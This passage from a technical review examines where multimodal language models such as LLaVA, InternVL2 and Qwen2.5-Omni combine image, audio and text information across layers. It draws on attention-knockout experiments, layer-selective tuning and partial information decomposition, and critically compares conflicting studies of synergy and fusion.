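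The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the question and the last position still passed through every layer in the image experiment, while no part of the input did in the text experiment. The collapse therefore shows that a language model needs its early layers for something, but not whether the words that supply the content have to pass through them. A closer match would replace the image with a caption and skip early layers only for the caption.

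Other measurements support the idea that the model works with meanings in the middle layers. Palacios and colleagues gave the models images from ten classes, with answer options such as "A: dog, B: cat", and changed which letter belonged to which class from one example to the next. They then looked at the last position and found its 30 nearest neighbours among the other examples. In LLaVA, the share of neighbours from the same class peaked at 0.9 in layer 12. The peaks for InternVL2 and OneVision were at layers 16 and 20. In later layers the share fell below 0.4, because prompts with the same answer letter moved closer together. (A comparison with captions of the same images, using a measure called information imbalance, also gives the closest match in the middle layers.)

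In each model, these peaks come four layers after the most damaging windows. This order makes sense if information from the image first moves into the text and the last position then represents the object. But the nearest neighbours describe only the last position, so they can't show when the object was identified at the question's positions.

### Tuning only the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues also repeated the second training stage, in which a language model learns to answer questions about images, but tuned only some of its layers. They tuned either one block of layers (6 to 16 in LLaVA, 8 to 25 in OneVision) or all the others. The table gives each result as a percentage of the result from tuning every layer.

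| Layers tuned | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Compositional | Captioning | All image tasks | Text-only tasks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 6–16 | 98.2 | 100.2 | 101.1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA, all others | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| OneVision, 8–25 | 101.2 | 99.1 | 100.3 | 98.3 | 100.4 | 100.0 | 75.7 |
| OneVision, all others | 98.5 | 95.0 | 100.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 100.1 | 79.0 |

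In LLaVA, tuning 11 layers in the middle works better than tuning the other 21, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. Palacios and colleagues also tuned blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths. The best blocks were in the early to middle part of each model, largely within the ranges in the table.

Tuning the middle layers rather than the others helped more on tasks that depend more on the image. This dependence is the score with the image minus the score without it, divided by the score with it. For InternVL2-8B, it is 0.74 on the English version of MMBench, a general test of image understanding, but only 0.23 on ScienceQA, where the text often gives enough information to answer. Across 18 benchmarks, the dependence (averaged over four models) had a correlation of about 0.5 with the benefit of tuning the middle layers.

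Part of LLaVA's 5-point gap may arise because tuning the outer layers damaged its language ability. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a text-only test of everyday knowledge, was 41.9% after this tuning, compared with 60.5% after full tuning and 61.4% after tuning the middle layers. Language damage alone wouldn't explain why the gap is larger for tasks that need the image, and OneVision has a 2.4-point gap on image tasks without any such damage. But tuning OneVision's outer layers gives slightly better results on captioning and compositional tasks, so the advantage of tuning the middle layers isn't general.

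The experiment by Palacios and colleagues supports the conclusion that tuning only the middle layers is enough to adapt the model. It does not establish their broader claim that these layers are sufficient for combining image and text, because the frozen layers still run and may help combine the inputs. Tuning everything except the middle layers also preserves 94–98% of performance, so the middle layers can evidently use image information without being retrained for it.

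A test on Llama-3.2-Vision-90B avoids this problem because it changes a model that has already been trained. This model receives the image only through separate cross-attention layers, which the researchers could switch off. Performance was 103.5% of normal with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, and 39.5% with only the others active. When the range was narrowed to layers 15–65, the figures were 99.8% and 44.6%. Although the design is quite different from LLaVA's, the middle layers again contribute most to performance. But this range covers more than half of the model, so the result shows only roughly where the transfer happens.

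### Later transfer in audio-visual models

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found the strongest effects much closer to the output. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes in video and sound, and prompted it to describe what could be seen or heard in 500 clips. Half of the clips had their own soundtrack, and the other half had one from an unrelated clip. Another language model scored each description against reference captions, and its scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for video).

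Sound and picture usually give the same information, so with the original soundtracks the model could guess the sounds from the picture. Blocking the generated words from attending to the audio then lowered the score for sound by only about 10%. With swapped soundtracks, it lowered the score by up to about 50%. Blocking the video lowered the score for what the model saw by about 40%. Selvakumar and colleagues applied the blocking in nine-layer windows. In both cases, the decline began in the middle layers and was greatest in the final ones.

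Video and audio also compete. The model described sounds with 60% accuracy when the soundtrack matched the video and 23% when it was swapped. Yet in the swapped clips, the words decoded from the audio positions with the logit lens covered 61% of the true sounds, so the model often failed to use information it had in a readable form. Blocking attention to the video in the final layers improved the descriptions of sounds by about 50% in relative terms. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the video suppresses the audio in those layers, though part of the improvement may come from the block leaving more attention for the audio.

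These cuts applied only to the words the model generated. Information from the audio and video could still reach the instruction at every layer and be passed on from there, so the results would not show an earlier transfer to the instruction. VideoLLaMA 2.1 showed a similar pattern. MiniCPM-o 2.6 behaved differently with the swapped soundtracks, and Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that its transfer may begin before the deep layers and extend over more than nine layers.

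### Choosing between two descriptions of a video

*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on choosing between a correct description of a short video and one with a small error. For example, the descriptions might differ on whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The test has 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos, divided equally into spatial, causal and temporal questions. The models were Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an earlier relative of the OneVision models above.

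Testa and colleagues blocked one part of the prompt at a time from accessing the video, in all layers at once. The table shows accuracy on the spatial and causal questions in percent, and changes in percentage points.

| Model and question type | Text only | With video | Whole user text blocked | Instruction blocked | Response blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 54 | 67 | −11.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
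| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 62 | 81 | −15.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 55 | 68 | −10.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 66 | 81 | −12.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

Blocking the user text, which includes the instruction and both answer options, removes most of the benefit of the video. On causal questions, Qwen's accuracy falls from 81% to about 65%, close to the 62% it achieves from text alone. Blocking just one option lowers accuracy on these questions by 2.6–8.8 points, whereas blocking the instruction or the response has almost no effect. The models therefore seem to compare the video with the options at the option positions, and the response relies on the result.

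Within the options, cutting off the nouns usually hurt performance most. Verbs mattered more for temporal questions, but this evidence is weak because both models scored below 50% even with the video. On sentences with "while", they chose correctly in only 13% and 17% of cases. According to Testa and colleagues, a bias in the probabilities of such sentences may explain much of this.

The study also plots the preference for the correct description against depth, and this preference grows from about layer 22. But these curves come from the logit lens, so they don't show when information moves from the video to the options. Each cut covered every layer, so the experiment identifies which positions receive visual information, but not at which layers.

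### Architecture, task or window size

The table compares the links and layers that each study cut. The last column gives the layers where the intervention had its greatest effect.

| Study | Model | Positions blocked | Layers cut at once | Greatest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Question from image | 9 | 0–4, then about 10 |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Instruction and response from image | All above a chosen layer | 20–40 |
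| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | All text from image, image layers skipped | 5 | About 8 |
| Palacios and colleagues | OneVision-1.5-4B | Same | 5 | About 16 |
| Palacios and colleagues | InternVL2-8B | Same | 5 | About 12 |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Response from audio or video | 9 | Final layers |
| Testa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Parts of the text from video | All | Not tested by layer |

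Window size can't explain the main disagreement. A wider cut should do at least as much damage as a narrow one. Yet Kaduri and colleagues cut off the image in every layer above 40 and lost almost nothing, while Selvakumar and colleagues found large losses from cutting only nine layers near the end. A narrow window may still miss a transfer that is spread over many layers, as perhaps happens in MiniCPM-o. Window size is less likely to explain why early windows were harmless in the models that Palacios and colleagues tested, since skipping six layers at once was also nearly harmless.

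With the same benchmarks and windows, the relative depth at which damage was greatest ranged from 0.25 in LLaVA to 0.44 in OneVision, so differences between models clearly matter. But these models differ in several ways, any of which could move the transfer to later layers. OneVision has a different encoder and language model. Its training also included 85 million image-text pairs between the two usual stages, followed by 22 million instruction examples, over 30 times as many as LLaVA's.

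The task affects which positions receive information from the image. When the prompt contains the possible answers or asks for a single word, most of the image information the model needs moves to the positions of the prompt's text. When the model has to write a description, the positions of the generated words also receive details directly from the image. There is less evidence that the task changes the depth at which this happens, since all six question types that Zhang and colleagues used showed drops in the same layers, though the drops differed in size.

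The late transfer in Qwen2.5-Omni could come from the model, the use of video and sound, or the conflict between them. Blocking only the response doesn't fully explain it, because InternVL2's generated words depended on the image mainly in the middle layers. A better test would give Qwen2.5-Omni still images and short questions, and block all text positions from the image in successive windows of layers. If the greatest damage moved to the middle layers, the task or type of input would explain the difference. If it stayed near the end, the model would be the more likely cause.

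### Removing the image after a given layer

If text positions no longer need the image after some layer, a model can drop the image vectors there to save computation. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) calls this early exit. Late entry instead keeps the image out of the first layers and inserts it at a later one. Several existing methods use one of these approaches. For example, Visual Token Withdrawal removes the image after a chosen layer, while DeepInsert withholds it until a chosen layer.

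After an early exit, no later layer uses the image vectors, so it doesn't matter how much they would have changed. Hartman and colleagues argue that it is enough for the text to take little from the image in the remaining layers. Late entry also requires the image vectors to change little in the skipped layers, because later layers use them. In OneVision, for example, the text doesn't need the image in layers 6 to 12, but skipping those layers still does great damage.

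For the second condition, Hartman and colleagues derive a guarantee from the cosine distance between a vector before and after a layer. Let $X_{\ell-1}$ and $X_\ell$ be the two vectors, scaled to length 1, and let $Z$ be the quantity to predict. If the average cosine distance between them is below $\varepsilon/2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_\ell] - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X_{\ell-1}] \rVert_2^2\right] < 2(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\,\varepsilon$$

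The left side is the average squared difference between the best predictions of $Z$ from each vector alone. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the best prediction from both vectors together can change as either vector changes. With an average distance just below 0.01 and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.08. With both equal to 5, the bound is 2, which is useless if $Z$ is a yes-or-no label, because the squared difference then cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes an ideal predictor for each vector, while the remaining layers of a real model were trained on vectors that had passed through the skipped layers.

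Hartman and colleagues use attention to measure the first condition, but attention is an imperfect measure of it. In InternVL2, attention from the generated words to the image is high in layers 0–5, yet the model describes pictures almost as well without access to the image in those layers. A method that kept the image wherever attention to it is high would therefore keep it in layers where it is hardly needed.

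Hartman and colleagues report that image vectors are highly redundant in both early and late layers of the models they tested. This agrees with the interventions on images. InternVL2-76B can do without the image after layer 40 and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B after layer 65, and intervening in the last five-layer windows does no harm in the smaller models. Qwen2.5-Omni is the exception, since removing sound or video before its final layers would probably take away information it still uses.

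A model may also need only a few of the image vectors. Kaduri and colleagues ran the instruction "describe the image" once, then kept only the instruction's positions and the 5% of image vectors that received the most attention at each layer. This reduced set contained about 200 tokens instead of 1,695. InternVL2 used it to answer further yes-or-no questions with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% when it processed the full image again. Accuracy was only 61% with the instruction's positions alone, where guessing gives 50%, so those positions lack much of the image information that specific questions require.

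Early exit gives an upper limit on the last layer at which the model needs to transfer image information, but it doesn't show when image and text have been combined. If LLaVA could answer the shirt question without the patches after layer 16, the text positions would have to hold enough colour information by then. But they might hold the colours of the shirt, the wall and the sky, and the model could still need the later layers to work out which one the question is about.

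## Defining integration by what two inputs say only together

The same vectors can contain information from both the image and the text before the model uses the question to pick out the right colour. Mixing scores would already be high at that point, and cutting the question off from the image in earlier layers would lower the probability of the answer. Neither test therefore shows when the model uses the two inputs jointly.

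Two facts can affect the same answer without the model using them jointly. The answer "Yellow" depends on the colour of the shirt and on whether the answer should begin with a capital letter. Suppose that one direction in the last position's vector raises the scores of "yellow" and "Yellow", and another raises the scores of all capitalised words. Removing either direction would change the answer, although the model only adds two separate contributions. In the coded-message prompt, by contrast, the coded bit implies opposite answers depending on the key, so no sum of separate contributions can give the right answer. Attention knockout would not distinguish the two examples, because it would show only that each answer depends on both inputs.

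A stricter definition of integration counts only synergy, the information about an outcome that two inputs give together but neither gives alone. Measuring synergy in bits requires a choice that researchers disagree about.

### Dividing information into four parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, give about a target $Y$ into redundancy $R$ (available from either source), unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ (available from only one of them) and synergy $S$. The parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual information:

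$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so mutual information alone doesn't determine the parts. It does determine the difference $R - S$, which is what remains after subtracting the joint information from the sum of the two individual amounts.

This difference is an older measure called co-information. As Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) explain in *Quantifying unique information*, a negative value indicates synergy and a positive value indicates redundancy. But a value of zero can mean that the sources have neither, or equal amounts of both. Separating synergy from redundancy requires a rule for calculating one of the four parts, and the equations then give the other three.

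Some cases need no such rule, as long as no part can be negative. Let the sources be fair coins worth 1 bit each.

- If $Y$ is the XOR of two independent coins, as in the coded message, neither coin alone gives any information about it. $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy.
- If both sources are copies of $Y$, each gives 1 bit and the two together still give only 1 bit. The second source adds nothing to the first, so $U_2$ and $S$ are zero. By the same argument $U_1$ is zero, which leaves 1 bit of redundancy.
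- If $Y$ equals the first coin and the second is independent of it, the second gives 0 bits. Then $R$ and $U_2$ are zero, and the first coin has 1 bit of unique information.

### When the target is the pair

Now let $Y$ be a pair of independent coin flips. For example, $Y$ could be the answer "yellow", "Yellow", "red" or "Red", where half of the shirts are yellow and half are red, and half of the prompts, chosen independently, require a capital letter. Colour and format each give 1 bit about the answer, and together they give 2. The equations require $R = S$ and $U_1 = U_2 = 1 - R$, so they allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit.

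Williams and Beer's rule considers each outcome $y$ separately and takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it:

$$R = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i)$$

$$I(Y{=}y;X_i) = \sum_x p(x \mid y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second formula gives the average amount by which knowing the source reduces the surprise of $y$. "Yellow" has a probability of one quarter, which is 2 bits of surprise. Knowing the colour leaves two possible answers, or 1 bit of surprise, so it reduces the surprise by 1 bit. Knowing the format also reduces it by 1 bit, and both reductions are the same for the other three answers. The redundancy is therefore 1 bit, which makes the synergy 1 bit and the unique information zero.

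Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead:

$$U_1 = \min_{Q \in \Delta_P} I_Q(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$$

The quantity after "min" is the information that $X_1$ gives about $Y$ to someone who already knows $X_2$. The set $\Delta_P$ contains every joint distribution that preserves how each source relates to the target, even if it changes how the sources relate to each other. Here the answer determines both colour and format, so only the true distribution qualifies. Someone who knows the format still lacks 1 bit of the answer, which the colour supplies. Each source therefore has 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy and no synergy.

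| Target | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both | Redundancy | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the sources | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same as both sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as source 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, Williams and Beer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair, Bertschinger and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

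### Why the definition remains contested

Bertschinger and colleagues argue that a source has unique information if a person who sees it can do better at some bet than a person who sees only the other source. Someone paid to guess the colour always wins by looking at the shirt, but wins only half the time by reading the instruction. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) also finds Williams and Beer's rule unsatisfactory. The usual complaint is that the rule checks whether two sources give the same amount of information, not whether they give the same information. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reports the criticism that the rule overestimates both redundancy and synergy.

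However, one could reasonably argue that the colour and the format give partly redundant information, even though they are independent sources. To the model, "yellow", "Yellow", "red" and "Red" may be just four vocabulary entries with arbitrary numbers, so nothing in the target marks one part as colour and another as format. If the answer is "Yellow", the colour rules out "red" and "Red", while the format rules out "red" and "yellow". Both rule out "red", and that overlap would be the redundant information.

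Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) compare 19 measures in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and find no consensus. Thirteen of them give no redundancy for the pair of independent coins, and the other six give some. The majority view runs into a problem with more than two sources, because Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that the two-source definition cannot be extended to Williams and Beer's general scheme without negative parts.

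Liardi and colleagues discuss an example that illustrates the difficulty. Two sources are coin flips, the third is their XOR, and the target consists of all three. The target has only 2 bits, because any two sources determine the third. Each source's bit is also available from the other two together, so 1 bit is redundant between that source and that pair. If independent sources share nothing, these three redundant bits are separate parts. They add up to 3 bits, but the target has only 2, so some other part must be negative.

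The choice of rule can change how redundancy and synergy appear to vary across layers. The data determine $R - S$, so two definitions that obey the equations differ by the same number of bits in redundancy and in synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that their definition gives the lowest synergy of any that meets certain conditions. Williams and Beer's older rule meets those conditions, so it never gives less synergy and could show synergy rising with depth merely because two sources hold more independent information about the target.

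### Choosing the sources and the target

Exact information can't measure integration in a transformer reading text when the sources are two parts of the prompt and the target is the vector at the last position. By the injectivity theorem, that vector almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so the target carries the same information as the pair of inputs. If the inputs are two independent fair coin flips, Williams and Beer's rule gives 1 bit of synergy after every layer and the Bertschinger definition gives none, whatever the model computes.

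A label from the dataset is also a poor target. In the coded-message prompt, the code and the key have 1 bit of synergy about the message before layer 1, so this synergy comes from the prompts rather than the model. The model's own answer is more useful, because if it always equals the XOR of two inputs, the model must have combined them somewhere. Using the provisional prediction at each layer as the target could show where, but the result would depend on the decoder.

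Even with the answer as target, the amount of synergy depends on the rule used to measure it. Suppose the question is whether a shirt is both yellow and long-sleeved, and that each property independently holds for half the shirts. The answer has 0.811 bits of entropy, and each fact alone gives 0.311 bits about it. Williams and Beer's rule and the Bertschinger definition both give 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) measures synergy in the same logical AND as how much one can disclose about the answer without revealing anything about either input, and gets 0.311 bits.

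The number of parts also grows extremely fast with the number of sources. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources, and the shirt prompt has 601 positions, so researchers have to group the inputs into a few sources or analyse pairs.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, analysed pairs, but their sources are attention heads rather than inputs. They proceeded as follows:

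1. Give a model 60 prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue, and have it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At each generated token, record the length of every head's output vector, which reduces the head's activity to one number.
3. For each pair of heads, take the two numbers at one token as the sources and the two numbers at the next token as the targets. An extension of the decomposition divides the information between them into 16 parts, one for each combination of a source part and a target part.
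4. Keep the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both.
5. Average these two values over all the pairs that include a given head. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

Averaged by layer, this score is highest in the middle of the stack. The pattern appears in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It also appears in DeepSeek V2 Lite when the sources are experts, the alternative feed-forward networks within its layers, instead of heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core, after a similar finding in the human brain. In Pythia-1B the pattern is absent at the earliest training checkpoints and develops gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

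They then tested whether the high-scoring heads matter. Removing heads from highest score to lowest changed the model's next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Noise in the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the most redundant heads lowered it the least.

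One experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half led to higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half or the more redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. The reinforcement-learning comparison used five runs per condition and the best of several late checkpoints from each run.

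### Synergy between heads that never interact

The method might find synergy between unrelated heads. The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's rule for redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas, one of whom also worked on the study, say it used minimum mutual information, a simpler rule that sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. When the inputs are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results, both rules give 1 bit of redundancy and therefore 1 bit of synergy. The heads' joint future is a similar target.

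Suppose two heads never interact. Each produces long and short outputs equally often, and its present output provides 0.2 bits of information about its next output. Together they provide 0.4 bits about their joint future. Under either rule, 0.2 bits count as redundancy, which leaves no unique information and 0.2 bits of synergy. Under the Bertschinger definition, each head would have 0.2 bits of unique information and there would be no synergy. The 16-part version divides this synergy further, so the study's score for such heads may differ, but that score is based on the same kind of rule.

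The middle-layer peak may therefore partly reflect heads whose activity is steady but unrelated. Repeating the analysis with a measure that assigns no redundancy to independent sources would test this possibility. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting a second measure from a different family and checking the whole procedure on simple cases such as XOR.

The score is also a difference between two ranks, so it can peak where redundancy is unusually low, even if synergy doesn't rise. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescale each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, so every curve reaches 1, however small the differences between the model's layers.

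The ablations avoid some of these problems because they show that the high-scoring heads matter for the output, but they don't show that synergy is the reason. The random heads came from the whole model, while the high-scoring ones are concentrated in the middle layers, so depth alone might explain why ablating the high-scoring heads did more damage. A fairer comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers, as Gao and Gao did in their study of learning from examples.

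### From heads back to inputs

Even if the synergy between heads is real, it is weak evidence of which inputs the model combines. The length of a head's output doesn't show which positions the head attended to or what information it moved. Two heads with high synergy could both be reading the same word, and a single head could combine two facts without any synergy with other heads. This synergy is about the heads' own activity at the next token, whereas Riedl and Rosas's criterion for emergence requires synergy about outcomes relevant to the task. They also caution that synergy in a system's observed behaviour doesn't establish a mechanism that computes jointly.

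Word pieces provide a counterexample to the idea that integration happens only in the core. The meaning of "poor" depends on "po" and "or" together, so joining them is integration of inputs in a strict sense, yet Llama 2 7B does it at a depth that the study assigns to the redundant periphery. It also does so largely in feed-forward blocks, which the main analysis leaves out. (Llama 2 was not among the models tested, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also place the joining of word pieces in early layers.)

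The middle-layer peak fits better with the combination of facts in two-step questions and the transfer of image details to text, which also happen around the middle of many models. But this shows only that they occur at similar depths. A direct test would remove the high-scoring heads and compare performance on questions that require two facts with performance on similar questions that require one. If these heads integrate inputs, performance should fall more on the two-fact questions. The MATH experiment did not include this comparison.

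Riedl and Rosas propose a related test that does start from the inputs. Their example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, and one has to combine it with the purpose of the trip to see that the car has to come too. They conjecture, and leave for others to test, that models' accuracy falls as the correct answer depends more on such synergy, even among tasks that people find equally hard.

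Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use the written steps of a model's reasoning, which have identifiable content, as the sources and the final answer as the target. They use the Bertschinger definition. If one step computes $3x$, the next computes $2y$ and the answer is $3x + 2y$, neither step determines the answer alone, and the information is mostly synergistic. When they introduced errors into one of the steps, both the synergy and that step's unique information fell.

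For real problems, another model wrote up to 50 versions of each solution with different numbers. A separate encoder converted the current step, the preceding steps and the answer into vectors, and each set of vectors was sorted into 10 clusters. A step counts as repetitive if redundancy is high relative to unique information and synergy. This test was 61.9% accurate at identifying the steps that annotators had labelled redundant, compared with 51.6% for a measure of textual similarity.

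The estimates for a single problem are probably rough, because 10 clusters for each of three variables allow 1,000 combinations, and there are only 50 versions. Riedl and Rosas warn that small samples inflate synergy. The decomposition also describes another network's encoding of the written text. It can show that an answer requires two steps jointly, but not at which layer the reasoning model combined them. Two studies of vision-language models come closer to locating where inputs are combined by taking the image and the text as sources, though they need special estimators.

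## Two studies of one model that disagree about fusion

In early 2026, two groups used partial information decomposition to follow images and text through the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both report three phases, but they describe different processes. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) concludes that the model translates visual evidence into language and makes little joint use of the two inputs. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) finds that synergy grows in the middle-to-late layers and jumps at the last layer.

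### Vision translated into language

Wu and colleagues used six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. For each type they kept at least 900 questions that the model answered correctly. At every layer they averaged the vectors of all image positions into one vector and those of all question positions into another, and used these two averages as the sources. They describe the target as the task label in the main text, but in the appendix they describe it as the logit of the correct answer, the model's raw score for that token.

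Each average has 4,096 numbers, too many for a direct estimate from samples of this size. Their estimator, PID Flow, therefore simplifies the data in three steps:

1. Principal component analysis reduces each vector to a few dozen numbers that preserve 95% of its variance.
2. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network, reshapes the numbers so that they roughly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).
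3. For Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, mutual information has a simple formula, $I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' individual amounts, and the other three parts follow by subtraction.

The unique information in the image vector is highest at layers 0–1 and then declines. The unique information in the question vector dips around layer 13 and rises steeply from about layer 19. Wu and colleagues divide the layers into visual injection (0–10), consolidation (10–20) and decision-making in language (20–32), and call the whole process modal transduction. The table gives their last-layer results in bits, with totals and percentages calculated from them.

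| Question type | Redundancy | Unique to language | Unique to vision | Synergy | Total | Synergy, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 19.03 | 9.0 |
| ChooseCat | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 31.99 | 11.1 |
| ChooseRel | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 20.11 | 3.2 |
| CompareAttr | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 25.60 | 3.2 |
| LogicalObj | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 13.62 | 2.6 |
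| QueryAttr | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 23.32 | 2.5 |

By this count, language-unique information makes up 82% of the total on average. LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses up to four times as many image tokens, gave 81% and very similar curves. Synergy exceeds 2% for every type of question and reaches 11% for one, although the abstract gives a figure below 2%. Language-unique information still dominates for five of the six types.

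### Synergy that appears late

Xiu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because their estimator needs a target with few possible values. The target is the answer letter the model chooses, whether or not it is correct. Their layer-wise analysis covers MMBench, which has two to four options per question, and PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with four options each.

The sources are the average image embedding and the average text embedding as they enter the language model. The researchers run the model once with both inputs, once with noise in place of the text, and once with noise in place of the image. The noise has the same mean and spread as real embeddings. Xiu and colleagues list five inputs to the estimator: the two average embeddings and the predictions from the three runs.

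The estimator, BATCH, comes from *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023). It uses the Bertschinger definition, in which synergy is the information the two sources actually give together, minus the least they could give if only their separate relations to the answer stayed the same. To find this minimum, BATCH scores every pairing of image $i$ and text $j$ in a batch of examples, for every answer $y$:

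$$A_{ijy} = \exp\big(f_1(x_{1,i},y)\cdot f_2(x_{2,j},y)\big)$$

It rescales the rows and columns of these scores until they match the separate image-answer and text-answer relations. Gradient descent then adjusts the networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ to minimize the joint information. The synergy is the actual information minus this minimum.

To track how the four parts change across layers, Xiu and colleagues apply the logit lens to each layer and decompose its provisional prediction instead of the final one. In LLaVA-1.5, all four parts are close to zero in the early layers, which they call the silent phase. Language-unique information then rises to a plateau, while synergy rises and then falls. At the last layer, language-unique information drops and synergy jumps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B follows the same broad sequence, but InternVL3-2B lacks the final drop in language-unique information. They left out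 the larger Qwen and InternVL models because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions in those models' intermediate layers.

A wider comparison, which measured synergy at the output of 26 models, suggests that it reflects a real property of the models. On MMBench and on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlations of about 0.75). They also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (0.81 and 0.74). Both relationships were weaker on PMC-VQA and on Reefknot, a test about relations between objects.

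### The sources determine what counts as fusion

The two studies differ in nearly every choice that matters for a decomposition.

| | Wu and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Six GQA types, correctly answered | MMBench and PMC-VQA, all answers |
| Sources | Average image and question vectors at each layer | Average image and text embeddings at the input |
| Target | Correct answer's logit, or the task label | Model's choice among answer letters |
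| What varies with depth | The sources | The logit-lens prediction |
| Estimator | PID Flow | BATCH |
| Redundancy | Smaller of the two individual amounts | Bertschinger definition |
| Largest part at the end, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unique to language | Synergy |

In the first study, "language" refers to a place in the model, so the colour of a shirt counts as information in the language source once it has moved from the image to the question positions. In the second study, the colour always counts as coming from the image, however many layers ago it moved.

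Suppose, for example, that an image shows either a yellow or a red shirt. The question asks for "A" if the shirt is yellow and "B" if it is red, or the reverse, and all four combinations of colour and question are equally common. As in the coded-message prompt, the image and the question have 1 bit of synergy about the answer. Suppose also that in layer 10, attention carries the colour to the question positions and the feed-forward block computes the letter there, but the logit lens can first decode the letter at the last position only after layer 20. With exact estimates, the two approaches would give the following results.

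| After layers | Sources from each layer, final answer as target | Sources from the input, lens prediction as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1 bit of synergy | No information |
| 10–19 | 1 bit unique to language | No information |
| 20–32 | 1 bit unique to language | 1 bit of synergy |

The model fuses its inputs once, in layer 10, but neither approach's final value shows in which layer this happened. The first approach ends with language-unique information and the second with synergy, both because the fusion succeeded. The opposite results for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore needn't contradict each other. As with XOR, the definition of redundancy makes no difference here.

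The example doesn't explain why Wu and colleagues also find little synergy in the earliest layers, before much information can have moved, but the Gaussian formula may. If each input is coded as +1 or −1, the answer is their product, which has zero correlation with either input and with any weighted sum of the two. The formula would then give 0 bits in total, although the two inputs determine the answer completely. It can measure some kinds of synergy, such as when one source helps to cancel the noise in another, but it can't detect this kind of conditional rule.

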